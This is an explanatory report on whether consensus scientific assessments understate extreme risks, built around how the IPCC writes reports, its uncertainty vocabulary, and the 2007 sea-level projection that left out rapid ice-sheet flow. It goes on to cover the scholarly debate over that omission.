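# Do Consensus Scientific Assessments Understate Extreme Risks? The IPCC Record and Reports on AI Risk

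## What is a scientific assessment, and what would make one too conservative?

A scientific assessment is a review of existing research, written for people who have to make decisions and cannot read all the research. An assessment body is an organisation that produces such reviews and does no new research. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded in 1988. Newer bodies do similar work on biodiversity and, most recently, on artificial intelligence.

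The IPCC asks many experts to agree on one account of the evidence. Some critics think this search for agreement makes the result too mild. This report uses "consensus conservatism" to mean the alleged tendency of such assessments to understate how bad things could get. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007), an influential statement of the complaint, argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, and that policymakers now needed to understand the extremes that consensus "may exclude or downplay". The critics' main example is still an IPCC sea-level projection from the same year, which left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow.

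Testing the complaint requires knowing how assessments are written and what "understate" means. An estimate can understate a risk in several ways, and not all of them suggest that scientists lean toward reassurance.

### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC has 195 member governments. Their representatives, meeting as "the Panel", take the main decisions, and scientists write the reports. The IPCC divides its authors among three working groups (IPCC, 2024). Working Group I covers the physical science of climate, including sea level. Working Group II covers impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, and Working Group III covers mitigation, or ways to limit climate change. In each cycle, every group produces a volume, and a Synthesis Report draws the volumes together. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* puts the length of a cycle at six to seven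 years.

A scoping meeting first drafts an outline. The governments then decide whether they want the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. This step can stall. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed on 4 December 2026 to fund another year of the Seventh Assessment, after failing at six meetings in a row to settle both its budget and its timeline. They put off the timeline again, to a meeting in Singapore in March. The writing has gone ahead in the meantime, and the IPCC (2026) scheduled the expert review of Working Group I's first draft for August to October 2026.

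Governments and observer organisations nominate the authors, and the leaders of each working group choose among the nominees. According to the IPCC (2024), they chose 743 experts from about 2,827 nominations for the Sixth Assessment. The IPCC also tries to balance regions, scientific views, men and women, and new and experienced authors. The authors are volunteers who share responsibility for their whole chapter, so each chapter team has to find wording that all its members can support.

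Each volume then goes through several drafts. Outside experts comment on the first draft. Experts and governments comment on the second, which comes with a first draft of the Summary for Policymakers, the short front section that most readers will see. Governments then comment in writing on the final draft of that summary. The IPCC (2024) counted 78,007 comments on the Working Group I volume of the Sixth Assessment and 206,478 on the assessment as a whole. The authors must answer in writing every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC publishes the answers. Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who check that the authors have dealt with the comments and that the text reports real controversies.

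Finally, the governments meet to endorse the volume. They approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it, but only "accept" the chapters as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject. According to the IPCC (2024), the authors attend the session so that any change to the summary stays consistent with the chapters.

An IPCC report rests on two agreements, one among the scientists who write each chapter and one between scientists and governments over the summary, which governments approve line by line. In *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, De Pryck and Hulme (2022) treat these as different forms of consensus. The distinction helps show where any understatement arose. If an alarming possibility appears in a chapter but not in the summary, it was left out when the summary was drafted or approved, perhaps under pressure from governments.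 If the chapter lacks it too, line-by-line approval is probably not the cause.

Formally, neither agreement has to be unanimous. Under the IPCC's governing principles, the Panel must use "all best endeavours to reach consensus", but if it fails, the report must explain the differing views and record them on request. The IPCC (2013) also requires lead authors to record views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus but that are still scientifically or technically valid.

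Formal dissent is rare, and the best-known cases come from governments. *Aspiring to consensus* (Skea, 2025), a talk by the IPCC's current chair, gives several examples. In 2007 Austria used a footnote to disagree with a sentence on the future share of nuclear power. In 2018 Saudi Arabia objected to references to countries' climate pledges in the special report on 1.5°C of warming. Neither case involves a scientist who thought that a range should extend higher. Minority scientific views of that kind depend on the chapter team to include them, and De Pryck and Hulme found that observers and participants disagree about how fully this happens. Some see the IPCC's consensus as a lowest common denominator, while others think it includes the full range of expert opinion.

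### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors express uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out two scales that are easy to confuse. One is for likelihood, and its terms stand for probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
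| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A "likely range" is therefore a range that the authors judge to have at least a 66% chance of containing the outcome, which leaves up to about a third of the probability outside it. The term doesn't specify how this remainder is split between the two ends. If it is split evenly, the chance of an outcome above the top of the range could be as high as 17%. So the top of a likely range may not be close to a worst case, though many readers assume it is.

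The other scale rates confidence, meaning how well supported a finding is, from "very low" to "very high". Authors set the level by combining their judgments of the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the degree of agreement (low, medium or high). Mastrandrea and colleagues say that confidence is not a probability. For example, a forecaster who knows a coin is fair can have very high confidence in a 50% chance of heads, while someone who has heard one rumour that the coin is loaded might put heads at 90%, with low confidence.

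Under the rule that links the two scales, authors should state a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. If they can give a range but cannot defend a probability for it, they should attach only a confidence level. If they barely understand the process, they should describe the evidence in words and explain what governs the outcome. This sensibly guards against false precision, but it also means that the least understood processes are the most likely to end up without a number, and a reader who looks only at the numbers will miss them.

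The system has never worked perfectly. As an example of over-enthusiastic use, Skea gives a Fifth Assessment sentence about emission paths "at least about as likely as not to limit warming to below 2°C". Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three later special reports, notes earlier criticism that authors had applied the framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remained unclear.

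### Tails and percentiles

A tail risk is an improbable but very harmful outcome that is far from the central estimate. Researchers usually describe tails using percentiles. The 95th percentile, for example, is the value that the outcome has a 5% chance of exceeding.

An invented example shows why tails matter. A coastal town has a wall that can cope with 83 centimetres of sea-level rise. The rise by 2100 follows a bell curve centred on 50 centimetres, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 20. The middle 66% of the curve runs from about 31 to 69 centimetres, so anyone who reads only the likely range will think the wall is high enough. But the 95th percentile is 83 centimetres, and one time in twenty the sea comes over. If the town loses $10 million when the wall holds and $1 billion when it fails, its expected loss in millions is

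0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 59.5

and 50 of those 59.5 million come from the one case in twenty. The town could know the middle of the curve perfectly and still have almost no idea what it stands to lose. Mastrandrea and colleagues make the same point in general terms: since risk combines probability with consequence, they encourage authors to report on the tails, with numbers where possible.

### Three ways to understate a risk

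In the same town, the true chance that the sea tops the wall is 5%, and the assessors may misjudge it in different ways.

**The central estimate is too low.** The assessors get the spread right but centre the curve on 40 centimetres, which makes the chance of topping the wall appear to be 1.6%.

**The range is too narrow.** They centre the curve on 50 centimetres but give it a standard deviation of 10. The likely range shrinks to about 40 to 60 centimetres, and the chance of topping the wall appears to be about 1 in 2,000. This mistake is much worse for the town than setting the centre too low, even though the headline figure is right.

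**A component is missing.** Here the published curve is correct for everything it covers, but the assessors leave out one poorly understood process or mention it without a number. That process has a one-in-ten chance of adding 60 centimetres, which raises the real chance from the published 5% to nearly 14%.

The missing component is the hardest of these to judge, because the assessors may have disclosed it. If a sentence beside the range states that it excludes the process, no individual statement is false, but the assessment as a whole may still mislead, depending on how readers use the number. Michael Oppenheimer, a geoscientist at Princeton and an IPCC lead author, told Peck (2007) that a consensus tends to leave out the parts people disagree about, and that these may be the most important parts because the biggest changes could lie there. His claim is about missing components, and it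 could be true even if nobody lowered an estimate.

The debate over consensus conservatism depends on the distinction between range narrowing and directional bias. Range narrowing means stating a range that does not extend far enough at the top, the bottom or both. Directional bias means making estimates that lean systematically one way, here toward the less alarming side. The town's narrow range, with its standard deviation of 10, shows only range narrowing, because it understates the chance of a very small rise as much as the chance of a very large one.

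Given enough past projections, the two errors leave different traces. Take thirty likely ranges for quantities that scientists have since measured. If the authors judged well, about ten outcomes at most should lie outside. If eighteen do, nine of them worse than projected and nine milder, the ranges were too narrow but nobody leaned. If only ten do and all ten are worse than projected, the number of misses is acceptable and the pattern is not: ten fair coins all land heads once in 1,024 tries. (Real projections are less independent than coins, since one wrong assumption about emissions can push several of them off in the same direction.)

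Agreement could easily make a group's range too narrow without making it lean toward reassurance. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stay closer to earlier values than the evidence justifies. They suggest that each author write down a personal judgment before the discussion starts, since otherwise the group's range may be too narrow. But a group can pull its most relaxed member toward the middle as well as its most worried one, and anchoring to earlier values biases estimates in one direction only if the evidence has moved mostly one way since the last report.

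Assessments will be biased in one direction only if something pushes them harder that way. One candidate is scientific norms, which Keynyn Brysse and colleagues hypothesize lead researchers to err "on the side of least drama". Their hypothesis is about scientists in general, so it could hold even if the IPCC stopped working by consensus.

The distinction matters little to the town, since only an outcome at the upper end of the range can flood it. Planners need to know if IPCC ranges are too narrow, but showing that they are does not by itself show that the IPCC plays down climate change.

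### Two meanings of "conservative"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "conservative". Scientists usually call an estimate conservative when it claims no more than the evidence supports, whereas an engineer calls a design conservative when it allows for the worst. Mastrandrea and colleagues touch on the statistical version of this difference. Authors can frame a finding to minimise either false positives (reporting an effect that does not exist) or false negatives (missing one that does). The choice changes what information the reader gets.

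Because nobody understands the town's one-in-ten process well, a scientist who is conservative in the first sense leaves the extra 60 centimetres out of the projection until the evidence improves. A conservative engineer adds 60 centimetres to the wall for the same reason. Both are being careful, but the wall could be too low if the engineer assumes the scientist's figure already includes that margin. "Consensus conservatism" means the scientist's kind of caution.

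## What did the IPCC leave out of its 2007 sea-level projections?

The IPCC's 2007 sea-level projections did leave out a component. The Summary for Policymakers for the first volume of its Fourth Assessment Report, released on 2 February 2007, included a table of projected sea-level rise under six emissions scenarios, measured from the 1980–1999 average to the 2090–2099 average. The projections ranged from 0.18 m at the bottom of the lowest scenario to 0.59 m at the top of the highest, and "18 to 59 centimetres" became the headline figure.

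The IPCC disclosed the omission in the table's column heading, which read "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". However, the range, whose upper end is 0.59 m, does include some ice flow.

### The components

The volume's chapter on climate projections breaks the total down. For the highest scenario, called A1FI, which assumes rapid economic growth powered by fossil fuels, the IPCC (2007) gave these ranges:

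| Component | Range (m) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal expansion | 0.17 to 0.41 | Seawater takes up more space as it warms |
| Glaciers and ice caps | 0.08 to 0.17 | Ice outside the two great ice sheets melts |
| Greenland surface mass balance | 0.02 to 0.12 | Extra melting exceeds extra snowfall |
| Antarctic surface mass balance | −0.14 to −0.03 | Extra snowfall exceeds extra melting |
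| All land ice | 0.04 to 0.23 | The three ice rows above, plus recent ice flow held constant |
| **Total sea-level rise** | **0.26 to 0.59** | Thermal expansion plus all land ice |
| Scaled-up ice discharge (not in the total) | −0.01 to 0.17 | Ice flow speeds up as the planet warms |

Thermal expansion is the largest contribution, making up 70 to 75% of the central estimate in every scenario. It is projected using climate models that simulate how quickly heat moves from the surface into the deep ocean.

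The glacier term comes from a simpler formula. The IPCC assumed that glaciers add about 0.8 ± 0.2 mm a year to sea level for each degree of warming above the temperature at which they would hold steady, and it reduced that rate as the glaciers shrank. Estimates of the world's remaining glacier ice ranged from 0.15 to 0.37 m of sea level, so the term has a limit and barely differs between the coolest and hottest scenarios.

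For the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica, the IPCC began with surface mass balance, which is snowfall minus surface melting and evaporation. Greenland's edges are warm enough for melting to exceed snowfall. Most of Antarctica is too cold to melt at the surface, and warmer air brings it more snow. The added snow stores water on land, so the Antarctic row is negative.

The IPCC's 2007 projections included almost no net sea-level rise from the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, although Greenland alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 7 metres. In *The IPCC sea level numbers* (2007), Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer who had been in the German delegation at the approval session, added up the best estimates for the A1FI scenario: 28 centimetres from thermal expansion, 12 from glaciers, minus 3 from the surfaces of the ice sheets, and 3 from recent ice flow. The ice sheets' net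 contribution is therefore zero, and the total is 40 centimetres.

### Which ice flow was in, and which was out

An ice sheet can also lose ice without melting at the surface, when its glaciers flow faster into the sea. This is called dynamic ice loss. By 2007 scientists had seen glaciers on the Antarctic Peninsula speed up after the Larsen B ice shelf in front of them collapsed, and Jakobshavn Glacier in Greenland speed up after losing its floating tongue. In both places the floating ice seems to have been holding back the ice on land. Much of West Antarctica also rests on ground below sea level, where thinning ice can lift off the ground and float, reducing the friction that slows the ice behind it. According to the IPCC, the continental ice-sheet models of the time did not include all the processes behind the rapid thinning at the ice sheets' margins.

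The published range includes two kinds of ice flow: the slow adjustment that those models could simulate, which changed the surface terms by a few percent, and a fixed allowance of 0.32 mm a year for the recent speed-up. The allowance equals all of Antarctica's measured contribution for 1993 to 2003 plus half of Greenland's. A table reproduced in GreenFacts' *Observed rate of sea level rise and estimated contributions from different sources* puts each ice sheet's contribution at about 0.21 mm a year, so the sum is 0.21 + 0.105, or roughly 0.32. The uncertainty was ±0.35 mm a year, larger than the allowance itself. Over 110 years, the allowance adds 3.5 centimetres.

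The range leaves out any further acceleration. The IPCC considered three possible futures for the recent speed-up:

- **It fades.** The glaciers are adjusting to a one-off disturbance, and the extra flow dies away over about a century. This lowers the projected rise by 0.02 m.
- **It stays constant.** This is the assumption behind the published range.
- **It grows with temperature.** The extra flow is a response to warming, so it increases in proportion. This raises the upper ends of the ranges by 0.1 to 0.2 m, depending on the scenario.

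The third case uses a one-line formula. Between 1993 and 2003 the world was 0.63°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century, and the extra flow was 0.32 mm a year. For a warming of T degrees, the rate is therefore

0.32 × T / 0.63 mm a year

If the world warms by 3.15°C, five times as much, the ice sheets discharge five times as much extra ice, or 1.6 mm a year. This proportionality was not based on a physical model. The IPCC wrote that all three cases were illustrative, that it could not assess the likelihood of any of them, and that too little was understood to give a best estimate. It therefore had no better reason to include the constant case in the table than to include the growing one.

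Elsewhere in the chapter, the IPCC indicated how large the excluded part could be, using figures that did not appear in the Summary for Policymakers. If every Antarctic ice stream that drains straight into the sea, or through only a small ice shelf, thinned as fast as the fastest in the Amundsen Sea region, Antarctica would add about 1.5 mm a year to sea level. The IPCC called this an indicative upper limit for the century. It also cited a study in which meltwater lubricating the base of the Greenland ice sheet added up to 0.2 m by 2100, though other work on a nearby glacier found no sign of the effect. On longer timescales, the IPCC estimated that rapid discharge from Antarctica's existing ice streams could add at most about 0.6 m.

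Besides ice flow, the sea-level projections left out uncertainty in a feedback in which warming weakens the ability of land and ocean to absorb carbon dioxide, which leads to more warming. The temperature projections in the same table of the summary allowed for this uncertainty and reached 6.4°C, while the sea-level projections corresponded to at most 5.2°C. Rahmstorf roughly estimated that the missing warming would add 15 centimetres to the top of the sea-level range. That is about as much as the scaled-up ice flow would add, but it has had far less attention.

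The range also covers only the 5th to the 95th percentile of the model results. The IPCC said that it could not assess the likelihood of these ranges as it had for temperature. The 0.59 m figure is therefore the 95th percentile among models, which does not mean that the IPCC saw a 5% chance of the sea rising further.

### Working the sum

The published range for total sea-level rise has an upper limit of 0.59 m, although the upper limits for thermal expansion (0.41 m) and land ice (0.23 m) add up to 0.64 m. The total is lower because the errors in the two terms are largely independent, so both are unlikely to be at their highest together.

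The usual shortcut for combining independent errors is to add them in quadrature: square the half-width of each range, add the squares and take the square root. The calculation below is an illustration and not the IPCC's own method. Thermal expansion is 0.29 ± 0.12 m and land ice is 0.135 ± 0.095 m, so the combined half-width is

√(0.12² + 0.095²) ≈ 0.153

The midpoints add up to 0.425 m, which gives a range of about 0.27 to 0.58 m, close to the published 0.26 to 0.59 m. The IPCC used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random combinations of the uncertain inputs, and assumed that models with more warming also have more thermal expansion. Since warming also melts land ice, the errors partly reinforce each other, and the published range is slightly wider.

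Adding the scaled-up discharge, at 0.08 ± 0.09 m, gives

√(0.12² + 0.095² + 0.09²) ≈ 0.178

around a midpoint of 0.505 m, or a range of about 0.33 to 0.68 m. Simply adding the upper bounds gives 0.59 + 0.17 = 0.76 m.

The direct sum is too high for a 95th percentile because it assumes that all the terms reach their high values together. Adding the terms in quadrature probably gives too low a figure, because the discharge term is not independent of the others. It grows with temperature, as thermal expansion does, and it starts from the same uncertain measurement as the constant flow already in the total. A careful combination would fall between 0.68 and 0.76 m.

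The one extra term for which the IPCC published a number would have raised the top of the range by about 10 to 17 centimetres. That matters to anyone building a sea wall, but it does not greatly change the outlook for the century. Planners should have worried more about the possibility of a larger ice-flow contribution, which the IPCC did not quantify. The summary said of this contribution that "larger values cannot be excluded".

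### Did the IPCC lower its estimate from 2001?

In its previous report, in 2001, the IPCC had projected a rise of 0.09 to 0.88 m between 1990 and 2100. A reader comparing the two headline projections would conclude that the worst case had fallen by 29 cm.

Most of the drop comes from changes in what the range describes. Rahmstorf worked through the main ones:

| Change | Top of the range (m) |
|---|---|
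| 2001 headline | 0.88 |
| Remove the extra allowance for land-ice uncertainty | 0.70 |
| Stop at 2095 instead of 2100 | 0.65 |
| Give a 90% range instead of a 95% range | 0.62 |
| 2007 headline | 0.59 |

Other technical differences account for the last few centimetres. One of them, which the IPCC gave as the main reason the 2001 ranges were wider, is that the earlier method in effect assumed that errors in land ice and in temperature always went in the same direction. The central estimates hardly changed, with the midpoint of each scenario's 2007 range within 10% of the 2001 average for the same decade.

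Climate scientists who tried to correct the misreading sometimes overstated the importance of ice flow. On the day of the release, RealClimate's *The IPCC Fourth Assessment SPM* (2007), a post on a blog run by climate scientists, objected that the 2001 figure had included uncertainty about ice dynamics and the 2007 figure had not. That is true, but the 2001 allowance was tiny. It covered Greenland but not Antarctica, and Rahmstorf found that it was 10% of the Greenland ice sheet's computed loss. The 2001 report projected that Greenland would add at most about 9 centimetres under its standard scenario, so the allowance was roughly one centimetre. Nearly all of the 18 centimetres in the second row of the table must therefore be uncertainty about snowfall and melting.

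The 2001 and 2007 reports both left rapid ice flow almost entirely out of their ranges. In 2001 the IPCC stated that its range did not allow for instability in the West Antarctic ice sheet, and called major loss of grounded ice "very unlikely" during the century. It also cited an expert panel that saw a 5% chance of West Antarctica adding more than 0.5 m to sea level by 2100, and an equal chance of it lowering sea level by more than 0.4 m. "Very unlikely" is a fair description of a 5% chance, but the top of the IPCC's range, 0.88 m, did not include the possible extra half metre or more.

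By 2007, scientists had observed glaciers accelerating in Greenland and Antarctica. The IPCC wrote that the new evidence had again raised the possibility of larger changes than the models projected, and it did not repeat the "very unlikely" judgment. Although the IPCC was more concerned about the ice sheets than it had been in its previous report, its highest projection for sea-level rise was lower.

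### How 0.59 m became a ceiling

The misreading began before the report came out, and the IPCC's own *Draft Summary for Policymakers* (Alley, Berntsen and colleagues, 2006) encouraged it. The draft gave a central estimate of 0.43 m for A1FI, with a range of 0.28 to 0.58 m. It described the projections as "smaller than given in the TAR" (the 2001 report) and referred to a "reduced upper bound".

That December the *Sunday Telegraph* reported that the draft had halved the IPCC's sea-level forecast for 2100, from 34 inches to 17, according to Mongabay's *UN says man's global warming impact lower than thought* (2006). This compared the middle of the draft's highest scenario, 17 inches (43 centimetres), with the top of the 2001 range, 34 inches. A press release from the Senate Environment & Public Works Committee (2006), then chaired by the Republican James Inhofe, repeated that the IPCC had cut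 its "upper estimates by nearly half".

The text approved line by line was better than the draft on almost every point, and it was more alarming. It dropped the central estimates, and it replaced the sentence about smaller projections with a footnote explaining that the 2001 ranges would have been similar under the same treatment of uncertainty. The draft had put the effect of growing ice flow at 10 to 25% of the central estimate, or at most 0.11 m for A1FI. The final summary put it at 0.1 to 0.2 m on the upper ends of the ranges, and added that larger values were possible and that the IPCC could give no upper bound. The revision came so late that another chapter of the published volume still gives the IPCC's projection for a middle scenario as 0.35 m, with the range from the October draft.

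The climate models reproduced a sea-level rise of about 1.2 mm a year for 1961 to 2003, but the observed rise was 1.8 mm a year. The chapter acknowledged that this gap might mean the projections were too low. Rahmstorf and others tried to have the gap mentioned in the summary, but failed. The German delegation also proposed removing the constant ice-flow term from the table, so that the range would exclude recent acceleration entirely and the text could discuss it separately. This would have made the numbers slightly lower but easier to interpret. The proposal found no support, partly because the authors could not recalculate the ranges quickly enough.

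The caveats that remained were easy to miss. A reporter could copy "0.59" from the table without its heading, and the IPCC mentioned the extra 0.1 to 0.2 m only in the text, without adding it to the table's figures. In March 2007 the *New York Times* ran William Broad's *From a Rapt Audience, a Call to Cool the Hype*, which contrasted the IPCC's figures with Al Gore's film and gave the projected rise as "a maximum of 23 inches — down from earlier estimates". Twenty-three inches is 0.59 m, but the IPCC had expressly declined to give a maximum. The same month, Gattuso (2007) accused the media of ignoring good news about sea level in *March of the Lemmings*. A footnote there quotes the IPCC on its limited understanding of ice flow, so Gattuso had seen the warning.

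The IPCC's Synthesis Report, published later in 2007, said more bluntly that the IPCC did not assess the likelihood of sea-level rise, "nor provide a best estimate or an upper bound". Even so, in October 2009 a *Wall Street Journal* column repeated a claim from *SuperFreakonomics* that the sea would probably not rise much more than 18 inches by 2100. The claim apparently came from the 2007 projections, according to Media Matters' *WSJ column forwards outdated climate info published in SuperFreakonomics* (2009).

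Many journalists reported this omission correctly. Two days before the release, Borenstein's Associated Press story, *New Climate Report Too Rosy, Experts Say* (2007), reported that the draft figures left out the recent melting of Greenland and Antarctica. Mongabay's *Global warming report released in Paris* (2007) gave both the headline range and a possible further 8 to 20 centimetres from the ice sheets. More broadly, Mother Jones' *A Flood of Unusual Accuracy* (2011) describes a study of seven American and British newspapers between 1989 and 2009, which found that they had reported projections for 2100 accurately.

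Even readers of a newspaper that correctly printed the IPCC's range of 18 to 59 centimetres could take 59 for the worst case. In *Future Sea Level Changes*, the US Environmental Protection Agency led with the same range, then explained that faster ice flow could raise the upper figures to between 48 and 79 centimetres, and that the IPCC could not set a limit. The agency had to calculate those higher figures by adding 10 centimetres to the top of the lowest scenario and 20 to the top of the highest, because the IPCC had not done the addition.

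## Why did the authors leave it out, and were they right?

By the time IPCC authors wrote the 2007 report, they no longer trusted the ice-sheet models used in earlier assessments and could not agree on a substitute. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) gives the fullest account of what happened next, based on interviews with people involved and analysis of IPCC documents. Oppenheimer was already the best-known critic of the omission, so the study isn't neutral. But one of its findings counts against his own explanation, which makes that finding easier to believe.

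### How satellites discredited the models

In 2001 the IPCC expected Antarctica to add little or nothing to sea level for a century. *West Antarctic Ice Sheet collapse* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how glaciologists came to that view and then abandoned it. In 1978 John Mercer proposed that warming could destroy the floating ice shelves around West Antarctica, and that the ice behind them would then collapse and raise sea level by 5 metres. Two decades of fieldwork found no strong evidence of this, but European teams worked mostly around the Filchner-Ronne Ice Shelf and American teams around the Ross Ice Shelf. The remaining third of the ice sheet, which drains into the Amundsen Sea, was too remote for normal expeditions and had a reputation for terrible weather.

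The ERS-1 satellite, launched in 1991, carried radar that worked through cloud and during the polar night. In 1998 a team led by University College London reported that most of the Antarctic ice it had surveyed was steady, but that the surface near the Amundsen Sea was sinking by more than 10 centimetres a year. With only five years of data, the team could not rule out a run of low snowfall as the cause. The same year, another study found that part of the line where Pine Island Glacier begins to float was retreating by almost a kilometre a year. In 2001 a third study showed that the thinning was concentrated in the fastest-moving ice, a pattern that low snowfall could not explain.

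Vaughan thought it was no longer reasonable to warn of an imminent 5-metre rise in sea level, because much of West Antarctica looked stable. But the Amundsen Sea area alone held enough ice to raise sea level by about 1.5 metres, and could significantly speed up the rise over the next two centuries.

According to Van den Broeke (2007), in *Antarctica and the IPCC*, no existing glacier or ice-sheet model could simulate the break-up of ice shelves that satellites and field teams had observed on the Antarctic Peninsula, or the acceleration of the glaciers behind them. Scientists were also unsure whether the thinning near the Amundsen Sea was new.

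Jonathan Gregory, an IPCC author at the University of Reading, gave another reason for caution in Scienceline's *The Iceflow Cometh* (2007). He said some scientists were concerned that the changes were "transient effects", not necessarily due to global warming. Vaughan's account lends this some support. Pine Island Glacier sped up between 1974 and 1987, flowed steadily for about seven years, and sped up again between 1994 and 2000. Forecasters would soon have looked wrong if they had extrapolated the first acceleration or declared it over in 1993.

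### Chapters, authors and the deadline

The authors O'Reilly and colleagues interviewed agreed that the new data were the main reason for abandoning a projection. But the researchers also concluded that the way the IPCC organised its chapters and writing teams accentuated the uncertainty. The climate scientist Judith Curry reprinted those conclusions in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*.

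The IPCC covered sea level in a single chapter in 2001, but in 2007 it had separate teams review the state of the ice, the measured sea-level rise, the evidence from past climates and the projections. Van den Broeke praised the new volume because readers could read each of its 11 chapters on its own. This was a drawback for sea level, because the case for worrying about ice sheets depended on combining evidence from different chapters. Oppenheimer told Peck that the IPCC mentioned the evidence from past warm periods but more or less pushed it aside when it produced numbers. Curry singles out Gregory for trying to keep the chapters consistent with one another.

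The writing teams had changed too. *Assessing Assessments*, an earlier conference abstract (O'Reilly, 2009), lists the teams' composition and group dynamics as one of four causes of the outcome, along with the chapter structure, the methods for calculating uncertainty and the new data. It also suggests a simpler reason, that many authors may not have felt compelled to give an estimate, because they did not expect the ice sheets to be a main contributor to sea-level rise this century.

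The IPCC's deadline made matters worse. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues report in *Climate change prediction* that researchers were developing ways to estimate ice loss roughly, without a full model, but that their publications missed the deadline. Some of the methods and findings reached the writing team anyway. One such paper, by Rahmstorf, appeared in *Science* in January 2007, just before governments approved the summary. It used the past relationship between temperature and the rate of sea-level rise to project that seas would rise 0.5 to 1.4 metres by 2100.

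### The four options

Brysse and colleagues, including the three who wrote the O'Reilly study, identify at least four ways the IPCC authors could have handled the ice sheets.

The authors could have kept using the ice-sheet models and described the defects beside the results. The IPCC had usually done this, and readers could have traced every number to a published model. But satellites had shown that parts of the ice sheet were changing much faster than the models simulated, so the authors would have published figures they had good reason to think were too low. The top of the published range would also have been about 3 centimetres lower without the separate allowance for recent acceleration.

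The IPCC authors could also have printed several rough estimates side by side and discussed how credible each one was. This would have shown planners how far the specialists disagreed. There was a precedent in assessments of the ozone layer. *Characterizing uncertainty in expert assessments* (O'Reilly, Brysse and colleagues, 2011) found that ozone assessors had developed new ways to combine information about highly uncertain outcomes when they had no viable models. The IPCC authors considered printing the estimates, and Brysse and colleagues say they rejected the idea partly because the literature was new and had not yet passed peer review. They could also reasonably have worried that a rough estimate would gain authority from appearing in an IPCC table. The choice of estimates would have mattered a lot too, since including Rahmstorf's would have more than doubled the top of the range.

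The authors also considered calling their figures a probable lower bound. The best argument for this was RealClimate's (2007) point that the uncertainty about ice flow was "all on the side of making things worse". The label needed no new number, and readers would have been much less likely to mistake 0.59 m for a ceiling. Brysse and colleagues don't say why the authors rejected it, but there are two plausible reasons. The expert panel cited in the 2001 report had thought West Antarctica about as likely to lower the sea substantially as to raise it, and some authors may still have taken that possibility seriously. The label is also awkward to apply to a range. Even if the ice sped up, the sea could easily rise by less than 0.59 m, because the oceans might expand less than the highest model results suggest. The authors would have had to explain that the top of the range was probably too low,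 which is different from saying that the sea would rise at least that far.

The authors left out any further acceleration, held ice flow at its recent rate, and stated the exclusion in the table's heading. This separated what they could calculate reasonably well from what they could not. In interviews, Richard Alley, Gregory and Susan Solomon defended this as the best judgment possible with the information they had. But constant flow is also a forecast, and it is no better supported than growing flow.

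Brysse and colleagues call the choice "inherently less alarming than the available alternatives". That is not quite right, because the old models would have given slightly lower figures, but the choice was the least alarming option that took the new observations into account.

### The argument in *Science*

In September 2007 Oppenheimer and colleagues published "The Limits of Consensus", which centres on the omission. It argues that consensus reports draw attention to expected outcomes, and that policymakers and scientists then anchor on the published numbers when they interpret anything they hear later. The chapters explain the uncertainties, but in the summaries the caveats are "often cryptic or lost entirely".

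The article compared the sea level ranges in the 2001 and 2007 summaries. The top of the range had fallen, which seemed to imply that scientists had become less worried. Most of the fall came from changes in what the range described, so this comparison is weaker than it looks. The stronger comparison is that the 2001 summary gave a figure for what West Antarctica might add to sea level after the 21st century, but the 2007 summary did not mention the West Antarctic ice sheet, even though the evidence of change there had grown.

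Oppenheimer and colleagues saw the ice sheets as one case of a wider failure to deal with structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a model includes the right processes. They pointed out that carbon-cycle models left out the carbon in permafrost, and that most models of the cost of cutting emissions left out the way climate policy can itself speed up technical progress. The second omission probably makes emission cuts look too expensive, but it does not make climate change look less dangerous.

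Their historical parallel was the ozone layer. From 1974 onwards, scientists projected its depletion using the chemistry of gases. Most discounted reactions on the surfaces of particles, and nearly all the models left these out. In 1985 researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, which scientists could not explain without adding those reactions to their models. The case shows that a process missing from the models can turn out to be the most important one, but not how often this happens, because people tend to forget the neglected processes that didn't matter.

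The article proposed that the IPCC supplement models with analysis of past observations and with expert elicitation, in which specialists give their own probabilities. It also suggested that smaller groups, perhaps even "competing teams of experts", write short special reports on particular dangers such as ice-sheet loss. Full consensus assessments might then be needed no more than once a decade. Oppenheimer conceded to Peck that opponents of climate policy would exploit any disagreement the IPCC published, but he thought the field was mature enough to take the risk.

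Elicitation was the most useful of these proposals for the problem the authors had in 2007, because it needs neither a working model nor a body of published projections. It was also not new to the IPCC, which in 2001 had cited the results of an expert panel on West Antarctica.

Solomon, who had co-chaired Working Group I, and other IPCC authors replied in January 2008 with *A closer look at the IPCC report*. They accused the critics of "several misleading statements" and rejected the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led Working Group I to understate the risk of a large rise. They argued that the summary had disclosed the problem, and pointed to its verbal statements about ice flow. According to Skeptical Science's *How the IPCC is more likely to underestimate the climate response*, they also argued that the report had openly stated that no consensus could be reached on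 the size of the effect.

In *Response*, published in the same issue, the critics (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2008) said that words could not make up for a gap in a prominent table, because "numbers are powerful" and readers often ignore qualifications. They noted that people frequently cited 59 cm without qualification, and the newspaper coverage supports this. But they themselves describe the table as "indicating a maximum sea-level rise of 59 cm", which is the misreading they were complaining about.

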